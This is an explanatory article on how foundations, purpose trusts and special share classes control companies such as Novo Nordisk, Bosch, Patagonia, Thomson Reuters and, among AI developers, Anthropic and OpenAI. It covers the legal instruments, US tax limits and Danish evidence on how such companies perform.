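# Foundations, trusts and public-interest boards as controllers of companies that develop general-purpose AI

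## What it means for a company to be controlled by a purpose instead of by owners

Some companies are controlled by a foundation, a trust or a board that has no owners of its own and must use its power for a stated purpose. This body holds the votes that decide who runs the business, which in an ordinary company would belong to investors, a family or a parent company. The arrangement is old and, in northern Europe, common. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) found that foundations controlled a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Two leading developers of general-purpose AI now have versions of this arrangement. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's board.

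### From shareholder to manager

Tarn, an invented company, makes lead-testing kits for water utilities. It has 100 shares with one vote each, a board of five directors and a chief executive, Reece. If Reece runs the company badly, who can dismiss him?

The shareholders own Tarn, but in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, they cannot normally sack its chief executive themselves. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board manages the business or directs those who do. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can remove directors without cause, though they usually need a cause if the directors serve staggered terms. Delaware judges have protected the board's power to hire and fire managers. *Gorman v. Salamone*, a note by the law firm Hodgson Russ, describes a 2015 case in which the court struck down a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers.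 Only the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, could give them that power. So an investor with 51 of Tarn's shares who wants Reece gone has to replace at least three directors and then rely on the new board to dismiss him.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a case in Delaware's specialist business court, a shareholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook, argued that because most investors hold shares across the whole economy, Meta's directors should forgo profits that damage the economy as a whole. Laster (2024) dismissed the suit, ruling that directors owe their duty to their own corporation and to its shareholders as investors in that corporation. They may weigh the effects on workers or the public, but only as part of working out what will make the firm more valuable over the long term.

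Laster took seriously the problem behind the suit, which economists call an externality: a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, such as a factory's neighbours who breathe its smoke. He thought the effective remedy was regulation and other laws outside company law. He also noted that a company's founders could write different duties into its certificate. How far they can go is less settled. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024), commentators still disagree over whether Delaware makes shareholder wealth the compulsory goal or only the default.

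Directors face practical pressures to favor shareholders. In its 2023 statement *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic observed that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and that directors often receive part of their pay in shares.

### Putting the votes where there are no owners

A share in Tarn carries two kinds of rights. Control rights are rights to vote, to appoint and remove directors, or to veto decisions. Cash-flow rights are rights to dividends and to the proceeds if someone buys the company. When each share has one vote, the two go together, and the people with the most to lose have the most say. Companies don't have to work this way, and every structure described below depends on separating the two kinds of rights or giving both to an entity that nobody can sell for personal gain.

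A foundation is a legal person that can own property and sign contracts. It has assets and a stated purpose but no owners or members. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) calls foundations "self-owning institutions". A foundation may earn profits, but it can distribute them only for charity. A foundation that holds a controlling stake in a business is called an industrial foundation.

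Suppose Tarn's founder, Holm, gives 60 of the 100 shares to a new Tarn Foundation, whose charter commits it to keeping accurate water tests available. The foundation now has 60% of the votes and dividends, and no person can take either for himself. Reece is in much the same position as before, because the foundation's board can vote out Tarn's directors, and their replacements can dismiss him. But an investor who controls Tarn may use that control for his own benefit, while the foundation's board must follow the charter, and no shareholder can vote that board out.

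Hansmann and Thomsen write that the founder typically picks a foundation's first board, which from then on elects its own successors. Lawyers call this a self-perpetuating board. But some charters reserve a seat for a descendant of the founder, and the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the entire board of the Carlsberg Foundation.

Holm could reach a similar result with a trust, in which trustees hold property and must use it as the trust's terms direct. Most trusts exist for named beneficiaries, such as the founder's children, but a purpose trust exists to serve a purpose. Anthropic's is a purpose trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains how it works. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors but carries only a very small financial claim, and they choose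 their own successors.

Holm might leave all 100 of Tarn's ordinary shares with investors and create one extra share that pays no dividend but elects three of the five directors. Trustees holding that share could bring about Reece's dismissal without receiving any of Tarn's profits. The investors could not easily stop them, because under Delaware law only the trustees, as holders of the share that elects those three directors, could vote to remove them without cause.

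### Four arrangements that look similar

Other structures also reduce ordinary investors' control, and people often confuse them with control by a purpose. In each version of Tarn below, the board dismisses Reece, but the versions differ in who can replace the board and for whose benefit.

| Version of Tarn | Who can replace the board | Whose interests they may put first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Any shareholders with 51 of the 100 votes | Their own |
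| Foundation control | The foundation's board, voting 60 shares | The purpose in the charter |
| Founder with extra votes | Holm alone, with 14 shares carrying ten votes each (140 of 226 votes) | Her own |
| State ownership | The minister who votes the state's shares | Those of the government of the day |
| Cooperative | The water utilities that are its members, usually with one vote each | Their own, as customers |
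| Public benefit corporation with ordinary shares | Any shareholders with 51 of the 100 votes | Their own |

Founder control is the easiest to mistake for control by a purpose, since founders tend to talk about missions. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, held 13.6% of its equity at the time of Laster's ruling, yet had majority control because shares of his class carry ten votes each. If Holm had such shares and ran Tarn herself, nobody could dismiss her. She might use that position to protect accurate testing at the expense of profit, but no charter would prevent her from changing her mind.

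A state-owned Tarn, like one controlled by a foundation, has no private owner to enrich. But a foundation's purpose is supposed to stay the same after an election, while the minister in charge of a state-owned Tarn answers to a cabinet and a parliament, and a new government may want cheaper kits or jobs in a marginal district.

A cooperative's members control it, and depending on the type they are its customers, workers or suppliers. If Tarn were a customer cooperative, the utilities that buy its kits would have good reason to insist on accurate ones, but the households that drink the water would have no vote. Hansmann and Thomsen make a related distinction within European nonprofit law between associations, whose members typically elect the board, and foundations, whose boards commonly choose their own successors.

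Public benefit corporation (PBC) status causes the most confusion, because both AI developers use it. A PBC is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its certificate. A lawyer quoted by TIME called the form "a flexibility, not a mandate". The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. Under the same provisions, directors owe no duty to the people meant to benefit.

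Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no such single goal, because the statute requires them to balance shareholders' interests with others. The case concerned MPower Financing, a student lender and PBC that was running short of cash. A committee of its independent directors approved a rescue by two existing lenders. According to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, the deal gave the lenders debt convertible into shares, taking their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, and the court dismissed their claims.

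Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that a public benefit corporation (PBC) director's decision will generally stand if it is informed, disinterested and one that a sensible person could approve. This protects directors who want to turn down the highest bidder for the sake of a mission. But the deal in dispute would give lenders firm control of a PBC, and the company's PBC status did nothing to prevent that. PBC law governs what directors may consider, but shareholder votes determine who the directors are, so if Tarn adopted PBC status tomorrow, Reece would be exactly as exposed to its investors as he is today.

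### Why founders give control away

One classic motive is to protect a company's purpose from heirs, buyers and the pull of profit. In Hansmann and Thomsen's more personal account, an entrepreneur near the end of his career wants the firm to outlive him as a monument, often with his name on it, and does not trust future generations to keep it going.

The scientist Ernst Abbe built up an optical works in Jena with his partner, Carl Zeiss. He saw a warning in the fate of the Munich optical institute once led by the physicist Joseph von Fraunhofer, which, according to ABDO's *Zeiss Company History* (2019), was ruined when Fraunhofer's estate was divided after his death. In 1889, a year after Zeiss died, Abbe set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation, and in 1891 he transferred his own stake in the business to it. According to the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *Statute* page, he wanted to preserve the business,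 give its employees social security and pay for scientific research out of its profits.

The foundation still owns all of Carl Zeiss AG and of the glassmaker Schott. Its current statutes (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2024) allow it to sell shares in either company only to avert a threat to that company's survival, and only if every member of two governing bodies agrees. Two state ministers, from Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia, rather than sitting members, appoint the foundation's three-member Shareholder Council. The council votes the foundation's shares and so chooses the shareholder representatives on each company's supervisory board, where employees also have seats. The supervisory board hires and dismisses the executives. This comes close to state ownership, but the statutes oblige the ministers to act exclusively in the interests of the foundation and its companies. No charter could protect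 the firm from a government determined to take it. In 1948 the authorities in eastern Germany expropriated the works in Jena, and the foundation had to re-establish itself in the west.

The other classic motive is to reassure customers who cannot judge what they are buying. A utility cannot easily tell whether Tarn has switched to a cheaper reagent that misses low levels of lead. An owner who keeps the savings has a reason to make the switch, while managers who cannot share out the profits have less reason to. Customers who understand this difference may therefore prefer a nonprofit, and economists have long explained nonprofit hospitals and charities this way. Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that this explains Danish industrial foundations, since drinkers can judge a beer for themselves. In their account, the foundation reassures the founder.

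The argument also weakens when the foundation sits one level above an ordinary company. Tarn would still have outside investors holding 40 shares, and Reece might still earn a bonus on profit. The foundation would have to notice the cheaper reagent and act.

The standing worry about this design is that nobody with money at stake oversees the board. The members of an industrial foundation's board typically appoint one another and draw fixed fees. No hostile bidder can buy them out, and private parties generally cannot sue them for mismanagement. If they grow lazy, or too friendly with Reece, they lose nothing. Economists call the resulting waste an agency cost, and simple theory predicts a lot of it here. Hansmann and Thomsen report that Danish foundation-owned companies have on average been about as profitable as others, so the prediction is at least too simple. But profit is easier to check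 than whether a company is serving its purpose. If a board let the accuracy of Tarn's kits slip while earnings held up, the failure might go unnoticed for years.

### Why AI developers adopted it

Neither motive quite fits an AI company, because the people it most needs to reassure may not be its founders or customers. Anthropic's 2023 statement based its case on externalities. Anthropic argued that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over what they give and get, but the general public has no contract with the company and no way to charge it for the harm they suffer. It expected AI to produce externalities of unprecedented size, from national security risks to "fundamental threats to humanity", along with very large benefits.

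Laster's answer to externalities was regulation. Anthropic replied, in effect, that the law had not yet caught up with the technology. It also judged public benefit corporation status insufficient, because that status permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to anyone on the public's behalf. It therefore created a trust with the power to choose directors. OpenAI began differently, as a nonprofit founded in 2015 with the declared aim of benefiting humanity, but its structure reflects much the same concern. A developer's decision to train or release a powerful model may endanger many people who own none of its shares and buy none of its products, and in an ordinary company nobody with a vote has a duty to protect them.

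## The legal instruments that give a foundation or trust control

A founder who wants a company to serve a particular purpose can use several legal instruments to give a foundation or trust control of it. These instruments differ in how much of the company the foundation or trust must own and in how much power it keeps when the company sells new shares. Some give it much less than full control.

### Owning a majority

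The simplest instrument is ownership of most or all of the shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish industrial foundation, owns all of the holding company Novo Holdings, through which it controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the enzyme maker Novonesis. The foundation's articles forbid it from ever selling its Novo Holdings shares. They also require its board to block any issue of new Novo Holdings shares that would end the foundation's majority.

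A sole owner can replace the directors at any time, but staying a majority owner can be expensive. Suppose the Tarn Foundation holds 60 of Tarn's 100 shares and Tarn sells 20 new ones to investors. The foundation now has 60 of 120 votes, so it can no longer outvote the other shareholders. To stay at 60%, it would have to buy 12 of the new shares itself, and a foundation whose only asset is Tarn may not have the cash.

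### Shares with extra votes

A foundation can keep control of a company while owning less of its capital if the company issues two classes of share with different numbers of votes. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* page, each of its A shares carries ten votes and each B share of the same face value carries one. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles bar Novo Holdings from selling them. Investors trade the B shares in Copenhagen and New York.

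If A shares make up a fraction *a* of the capital, their fraction of the votes is:

10*a* ÷ (10*a* + (1 − *a*))

This equals one half when *a* is 1/11, or about 9.1%, so a holder of all the A shares needs just over 9.1% of the capital to outvote everyone else.

Novo Holdings is well above that line. Novo Nordisk's A shares make up 24.1% of its capital (107.5 million of 446.5 million Danish kroner in face value) and carry 76.0% of the votes. Novo Holdings owns the A shares and some B shares, which together give it 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes, according to its *Annual Results 2025* page. With those votes it can replace much of Novo Nordisk's board, as it did in 2025.

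New B shares erode this majority, because the A shares' votes stay the same while the total grows. Novo Nordisk has plenty of room: its B capital would have to more than triple, from 339 million kroner to about 1,075 million, before the A shares alone fell to half the votes. (Lately it has moved the other way. Novo Nordisk had slightly more B shares in September 2023, when the A shares carried 75.8%.)

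Novonesis has much less room. At the end of 2017, when the company was called Novozymes, Novo Holdings had about 25% of its capital and 71% of its votes, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Novozymes later merged with another Danish company, Chr. Hansen, and issued new B shares to pay for it. Novo Holdings now has 25.5% of the capital but 63.4% of the votes, because A shares make up just 11.5% of the total, based on the capital figures in Novonesis' *Articles of Association* (2026). That is not far above the 9.1% line. Without its B shares, Novo Holdings would have about 56% of the votes.

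A controlling body can resist dilution by voting against share issues that need shareholders' approval. If it has the money, it can also use pre-emptive rights, which let existing shareholders buy new shares before outsiders can. It is therefore unlikely to lose control suddenly. It is more likely to lose control gradually, through a series of deals that each seem reasonable but reduce its majority.

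Novo Holdings has 77.3% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which lets it block any amendment to the company's articles but does not guarantee that it can pass one. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting. If every share were represented, Novo Holdings would need the support of more than half of the capital that others hold. It also does not choose the whole board. Employees elect some of the directors, who have the same rights as the others under the board rules published by Novo Nordisk (2020).

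### A share with a fixed percentage of the votes

A company can prevent a share's voting power from being diluted by giving the share a fixed percentage of the votes instead of a fixed number. Anthropic's founders jointly hold such a share, called Class F. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, it carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters, however many shares Anthropic sells to investors.

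Tarn's foundation could hold 20 A shares with ten votes each, or a single share with 50.1% of the votes. In both cases, investors hold B shares with one vote each, and Tarn keeps selling them more B shares.

| B shares held by investors | 20 A shares as part of capital | Votes from 20 A shares | Votes from the fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20.0% | 71.4% | 50.1% |
| 130 | 13.3% | 60.6% | 50.1% |
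| 200 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| 300 | 6.3% | 40.0% | 50.1% |

The fixed share starts out weaker and can never meet a two-thirds threshold without other shareholders' votes, but fundraising does not reduce it. In a company with A and B shares, a founder or foundation that keeps raising outside money eventually has to share power with investors. A fixed share removes that check, so its holder keeps control until the company's charter ends the arrangement. Anyone assessing such a share should first look at the conditions under which it expires.

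### Votes in one body, money in another

In the German engineering group Bosch, the charity that owns nearly everything has no say in how the business runs. Bosch (2026) gives the current split in its corporate profile:

| Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity | About 94% | None |
| Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, a trust company | 0.01% | About 93% |
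| ERBO II, a nonprofit set up by the founder's descendants | About 5% | None |
| The founder's descendants | Almost none | About 7% |
| Bosch itself | About 1% | None |

The charity receives dividends, but it has transferred the votes attached to its shares to the Industrietreuhand. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* presents this as a clean separation between business and philanthropy that lets the charity do its work without questioning how the company behaves. When the descendants gave most of their stake to nonprofits in 2020, they kept 0.001% of the capital but around 7% of the votes, according to the Robert Bosch Stiftung (2020).

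People who vote without receiving dividends have little reason to drain the company of cash. They also have little financial reason to pay the charity generously, and the charity cannot vote them out if they don't. How they use their votes depends much on the voting body's own instructions. Bosch has described the Industrietreuhand's task as safeguarding the company's long-term existence, especially its financial independence. This purpose differs from the charity's and concerns Bosch's survival more than any benefit to the public.

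The American clothing company Patagonia made a similar split in 2022, but to fund environmental causes. Patagonia announced in *Kicking off its next 50 years* that the family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, had transferred all the voting stock, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, which has no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends its dividends on those causes. The trust controls who sits on Patagonia's board and any change to its charter, according to The NonProfit Times' *Patagonia Founder Transfers Ownership To Boost Climate Advocacy*. Holdfast receives whatever Patagonia does not reinvest, but because its shares have no votes, it cannot elect a board that would pay it more.

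Fortune (2022) objected that the Chouinard family had given away Patagonia's profits but kept control. The objection is largely right about who makes the decisions. Kenan Institute's *Is Patagonia's Yvon Chouinard a Stakeholder Capitalist or an Altruist?* reported that the family and a small group of close advisers would oversee the trust. But they now hold the votes as overseers of a trust with a stated purpose, and the profits go elsewhere. Whether this arrangement constrains them depends on who else can join the trust and who can enforce its terms, and the split between voting and nonvoting stock doesn't determine either.

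### A share for emergencies, with a permanent veto

A special-class share carries particular control rights and often no financial claim. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, has issued one to the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company. That company's directors must ensure, as far as they can, that Thomson Reuters follows the Trust Principles on independence and freedom from bias. Reuters set up the Founders Share Company in 1984, when Reuters first sold shares to the public.

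According to Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Founders Share Company can vote its share when an outsider acquires 15% or more of the voting shares or tries to gain control of 30% or more. The share then carries enough votes, alone or together with those of approved shareholders, to cancel out the outsider's votes or to form a majority. Dilution does not weaken this power, because the number of votes adjusts to the size of the outsider's holding. A meeting held for such a vote has no quorum without the Founders Share Company, so a bidder cannot hold the vote in its absence.

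But the trigger does not apply to Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, which already controls Thomson Reuters. Woodbridge owned about 71% of the common shares in April 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *Management Proxy Circular and Notice of Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026). The Founders Share Company has irrevocably approved Woodbridge as a holder for as long as the family controls it. This is in tension with the first Trust Principle, under which Reuters must never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction". Woodbridge has promised by contract to use its votes in support of the principles, so the Founders Share Company must rely on that promise and on its other main power, a veto, against the family.

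The Founders Share Company's veto applies without a triggering event. Thomson Reuters cannot sell Reuters to an unrelated buyer, make certain changes to its share capital or remove the provisions that protect the Founders Share without the Founders Share Company's written consent. Reuters also needs consent for material acquisitions and disposals. Woodbridge cannot use its 71% stake to override these requirements.

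A veto list works best against single, visible acts. An owner that wanted to weaken Reuters could cut its newsroom a little each year without selling it. A 2020 agreement partly addresses this by requiring Reuters to invest the licence fees from its news contract with LSEG, the London Stock Exchange's parent, in its own business. The Founders Share Company has only a right to be consulted on the choice of the agency's president and editor-in-chief.

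### The right to elect certain directors

Anthropic's trust elects and removes a majority of the directors through its Class T share, which generally has no vote on other shareholder matters. OpenAI's foundation has appointment rights through its Class N shares.

New shares cannot dilute this right either, because other shareholders have no vote on those seats. But enlarging the board can cost the trustees their majority. If the trustees of Tarn's special share elect three of its five directors and the board grows to nine, they still elect only three. To prevent this, the charter has to guarantee them a majority of the seats, or fix the number of seats and require their consent to change it.

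Because the share carries no general vote, its holder depends on the directors it elects for everything else. For example, it cannot vote down a merger at a shareholders' meeting, so it has to elect directors who will refuse to propose one.

### Why foundations rarely control American companies

Foundation-owned companies are common in Denmark but rare in the United States, and tax law is a large part of the reason. Section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code, which Congress passed in 1969, penalises a private foundation whose holdings in a business exceed a basic limit of 20% of the voting stock. According to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings* page, the foundation must count the holdings of "disqualified persons" along with its own, including those of its major donors, their families and its managers.

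Suppose Tarn's shares are worth $1 million each and Holm gives 60 of the 100 to an American private foundation. The foundation may keep 20, so the other 40 are excess holdings worth $40 million. Once the foundation's time to sell has run out, GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 4943* imposes an initial tax of 10% of that value, or $4 million, for each year in the taxable period. If the foundation still has the shares when that period closes, it owes another 200%, or $80 million. If Holm keeps 15 voting shares for herself, the foundation's limit drops to five.

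The law gives a foundation five years to sell shares it receives as a gift or bequest. The Treasury can grant five more if the gift is unusually large and complex and the foundation has tried to sell. Foundations that already owned companies in 1969 had 10 to 20 years to begin cutting their holdings, depending on how much they owned. So an American founder can leave a controlling stake to a private foundation, but the foundation can usually keep it for only a few years.

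A foundation cannot avoid the limit by holding its shares through a company like Novo Holdings, because the law treats shares held by a company as belonging proportionately to that company's owners. The limit rises to 35% only if the foundation shows that unrelated people have effective control of the business, so this does not help a foundation that wants control itself. The foundation may also hold nonvoting stock, which adds to its financial stake but not its control, as long as disqualified persons own no more than 20% of the voting stock.

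Congress added an exception in 2018 for a foundation that owns all of a company's voting stock and did not buy any of its stake. The company must pay the foundation its entire net operating income each year, after tax and a reasonable reserve for business needs. No major donor or member of a major donor's family may work for the company or sit on its board. Most of the foundation's board members must not be directors or officers of the company, or relatives of a major donor. The exception could suit a mature family firm whose founder is ready to leave, but it is close to useless for a company that needs outside investors, because they could hold no votes and the foundation would have first claim on the profits.

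Nonprofits outside the private foundation category escape the limit. Patagonia's Holdfast Collective is a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of nonprofit that can support political causes, and section 4943 does not cover it. Nor does it cover most public charities. American tax law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies for an exception, and the main exceptions are for churches, schools, hospitals and charities that get a substantial part of their support from government or the general public. A charity in one of these groups can own all of a company indefinitely. (Donor-advised funds and some charities that exist to support other charities do face the limit.)

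For a charity that relies on public support, this freedom depends on where its income comes from. If it starts with broad donations but later gets most of its income from dividends paid by the company it controls, it may fail the public-support test. It could then become a private foundation and have to sell most of its voting shares.

### Appointing directors, vetoing decisions and giving orders

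Suppose Reece plans to ship kits with a cheaper, less accurate reagent on Friday, and the body that controls Tarn finds out on Wednesday.

If the foundation or trust can only appoint directors, it cannot stop the shipment itself. It can ask the board to intervene and, if the board refuses, replace enough directors to change the majority and hope that the new ones act in time. But the new directors owe their fiduciary duty to Tarn, and they might look at the evidence and side with Reece. Anthropic's trust is in this position. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can change the majority of the board but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Appointment rights still matter between elections, because a director who can lose their seat has good reason to listen. They are better suited to a disagreement over strategy that lasts months than to one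 that lasts two days.

A veto is faster, but it applies only to a list of specified decisions. If Tarn needs consent to change a reagent, the controlling body can refuse on Wednesday and Reece has to stop. If the list covers only mergers and the sale of the business, the body cannot use its veto to stop the change. A veto also cannot compel action, so the body could stop Tarn from shipping the new kits but could not make it recall a batch that had already gone out.

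A right to give orders would cover both the shipment and the recall, but company law often doesn't grant one. In Delaware, even a sole shareholder normally has to work through the board. In Germany, by contrast, shareholders in a GmbH, the type of company that Bosch is, can pass resolutions that bind its managers. The Industrietreuhand, with about 93% of the votes, is therefore closer to being able to give orders than any other controlling body described here. To use such a power well, a controlling body has to know the business nearly as well as its managers do. The directors of the Founders Share Company, who need to meet only twice a year, would struggle to know it that well.

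## How foundation-owned companies have performed

Most of the statistical evidence on controlling bodies comes from Denmark, which has enough industrial foundations for researchers to compare their companies with others. Hansmann and Thomsen estimate that the companies these foundations control make up 70% of the Danish stock market by value. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) puts the foundations' own holdings at only about a sixth of the market.

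### Why economists expected poor results

In 1983, the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen set out the standard worry about agency costs in nonprofits, which is that nobody keeps the profit, so nobody loses money when the managers are lazy. According to Hansmann and Thomsen, the directors of Danish industrial foundations earned an average of about $13,600 a year, a third of what directors of other listed companies earned. Their average age was 64, so they were also unlikely to be looking for better jobs.

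Foundation ownership can also leave a company short of money for good investments, because a foundation cannot sell shares in itself and the company can sell only a limited number without ending the foundation's majority. The foundation has most of its wealth in one business, while an ordinary investor can spread the risk over hundreds. If these arguments are right, foundation-owned companies will earn lower profits, make more wasteful acquisitions and keep failing managers in their jobs.

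There are reasons to doubt the prediction. A foundation-owned brewery still has to compete with other brewers, and it will go bankrupt if it wastes money for long enough. Thomsen and Rose add that foundation directors may care about their reputations, and that a company that faces no threat of takeover can get through a bad year without cutting its research.

### Profits compared with those of other companies

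The longest comparison covers most of the years from 1982 to 2008. Hansmann and Thomsen combine three samples of Danish companies and report average return on equity, here meaning operating profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital.

| Period | Sample | Dispersed investors | Families | Foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1992 | From the 300 largest companies | 10.9% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
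| 1995–2002 | From the 1,000 largest companies | 9.1% | 12.4% | 14.5% |
| 2003–2008 | 109 foundation-owned companies and all listed companies | 12.7% (all listed companies) | – | 11.1% |

Foundation-owned companies did better in two periods and worse in the third, but none of these differences is statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them. Their returns varied less in the third period.

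Companies can manipulate accounting profit, so Thomsen and Rose used stock-market data. They compared the 171 companies that stayed on the Copenhagen exchange throughout 1996–1999, 20 of them controlled by foundations, on four measures. The first two were stock returns with and without an adjustment for risk. The third was Tobin's q, the market value of a company's shares and debt divided by the book value of its assets, which is high when investors expect good profits. The fourth was return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of total assets.

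Foundation-owned companies did not do significantly worse on any of these measures. Stock returns were about the same, but that is a weak test, because if investors already thought foundations were bad owners in 1996, share prices would have been low from the start and later returns could still have been normal. Return on assets was between 2 and 6 percentage points higher in foundation-owned companies, depending on what else the calculation included, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 20 companies in one group, the study could have missed a substantial difference in either direction. The estimates for Tobin's q ranged from 0.5 to 5.7 in a sample that averaged 1.4, so they are too unstable to show how large the effect was.

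The newest study is much larger. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) searched worldwide for listed companies whose largest owner was a foundation with at least 20% of the votes. They matched each with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. The final sample covered 296 companies, 97 of them foundation-owned, from 2001 to 2020. Foundation-owned companies earned 12.1% on their assets before depreciation, compared with 10.0% for the others. After adjusting for debt, age, growth and other factors, the gap was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points. Tobin's q was about 0.5 higher for foundation-owned companies.

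Schröder and Thomsen also tested the prediction that foundation-owned companies would make wasteful acquisitions. In the week around the announcement of a purchase, the buyer's shares beat the market by an average of 1.2% if a foundation controlled it and by 0.93% if not. The difference is small, and they measured every company against an American share index, which is a poor benchmark for a Danish share in a week when the Danish market moved differently from the American one. Still, they found no sign of the predicted waste.

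Industrial foundations, including those behind Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, helped fund this research, as the paper discloses. Thomsen is also an author of nearly all the Danish studies. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but there has been little independent replication.

Thomsen and Rose cite a 2002 study by Herrmann and Franke, who found German foundation-owned companies no less profitable than others, and perhaps slightly more so. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, found that German foundation-owned companies used more labour than similar firms. In the United States, Sitkoff and Klick found signs of waste at the chocolate maker Hershey, which a charitable trust controls, but they studied the market's reaction to a single incident. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that over the four years around that incident, Hershey's shares comfortably beat both its industry and the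 wider market.

### Stability, debt and jobs

Foundation-owned companies differ from other companies more clearly in how they behave than in how much they earn. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundations keep their companies for longer than other owners do. The companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. They also score higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

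Thomsen and colleagues offer commitment as the explanation. Workers may accept a demanding job or learn a skill that is useless elsewhere if they trust the company to keep them in a downturn. A foundation whose charter forbids it to sell the company can credibly promise that, but an owner who might sell next year cannot.

Survival and low debt are unsurprising in these companies, because they are partly what the founders asked for. Survival is also an ambiguous measure of success, because a company can disappear when a larger one buys it at a high price.

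The low turnover of managers is harder to interpret. About 6.5% of chief executives in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample left each year, compared with the 17% they cite for American companies. At those rates, a chief executive would last about 15 years in a Danish foundation-owned company and six in an American company. If Reece ran Tarn for 15 years, the foundation might have been patient with a good manager, or nobody on its board might have been paying attention.

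Evidence on pay is mixed. Børsting and Thomsen's 2017 study of Danish companies, as summarised by Schröder and Thomsen, found that foundation-owned companies had better public reputations, kept employees longer and paid higher wages. In their own international sample, Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies had lower labour costs per employee and spent more on training and career development. They suggest that people will accept less pay to work for a company whose profits go to charity. That could be right, but the results may also differ because the samples cover different countries and kinds of company, and the international one includes only listed firms. Foundation-owned companies seem to have cut fewer jobs during the financial crisis, though the estimates are weak.

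### The distance between a foundation and its company

These averages combine foundations that differ widely in how separate they are from their companies. In some cases, the same people sit on both boards, the foundation has no office, and its directors simply announce which body they are acting for. Other foundations resemble holding companies, with separate boards and offices and several businesses to monitor. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) called this separation "managerial distance" and asked whether it affects profit.

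For the 2018 version of the study, Hansmann and Thomsen renamed the measure the Foundation Governance Index. They started from a list of about 1,100 Danish industrial foundations and picked out those with the largest companies, which gave them 110 companies over 2003–2008. In each, the foundation held more than half of the votes. They left out banks, several of which had failed under foundation control. A company scored one point for each of the following:

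- No more than two members of the foundation's board also sit on the company's board.
- Outside investors hold some of the company's shares privately.
- Outside investors hold shares that trade on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation and the company have different addresses.
- The foundation's charter gives it a general charitable purpose.

The second and third items are mutually exclusive, so the highest possible score is five. The list is based on the idea that a board judges a company better when it is somewhat separate from it. Directors who also run the company would be judging themselves. A share price gives the board a measure of the company that is hard to ignore, a second company gives it something to compare the first with, and a charitable purpose gives it a use for the profits.

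| Score | Average return on assets | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.6% | 5% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 8% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 18% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 37% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 26% |
| 0 | 3.3% | 6% |

Some of this pattern reflects size, since larger companies tend to score higher and earn more. After adjusting for size, age, industry and year, each extra point was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher, which is large relative to the average return of 5%.

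However, returns were highest, at 9.4%, when a few of the foundation's directors, up to a quarter, also had roles in the company. On a typical board of six, that means one person. The return was 4.0% where the boards overlapped completely and 3.5% where they did not overlap at all. Hansmann and Thomsen infer that a foundation's board needs independence but also someone who knows what is going on inside the company. Only 7% of the observations had no overlap, so the 3.5% figure is based on very few companies.

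Two other results don't fit well with the idea that distance between a foundation and its company improves performance. Companies earned about 2.8 points less when the foundation had its own chief executive, and about 2.5 points more when a member of the founder's family sat on the foundation's board.

#### How distance might raise profits

Hansmann and Thomsen propose two mechanisms. The simpler one is that managers find it harder to win over a separate board, which hears less of their lobbying and shares fewer of their blind spots, so it sees sooner when a chief executive is failing. There is some direct evidence for this: each extra point on the index multiplied the odds of a change of chief executive by about 1.6, and the effect was stronger when profits were low. The generally low turnover of chief executives in foundation-owned companies therefore looks less like a sign of patience,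 since the foundations with the better-performing companies were also more willing to make a change.

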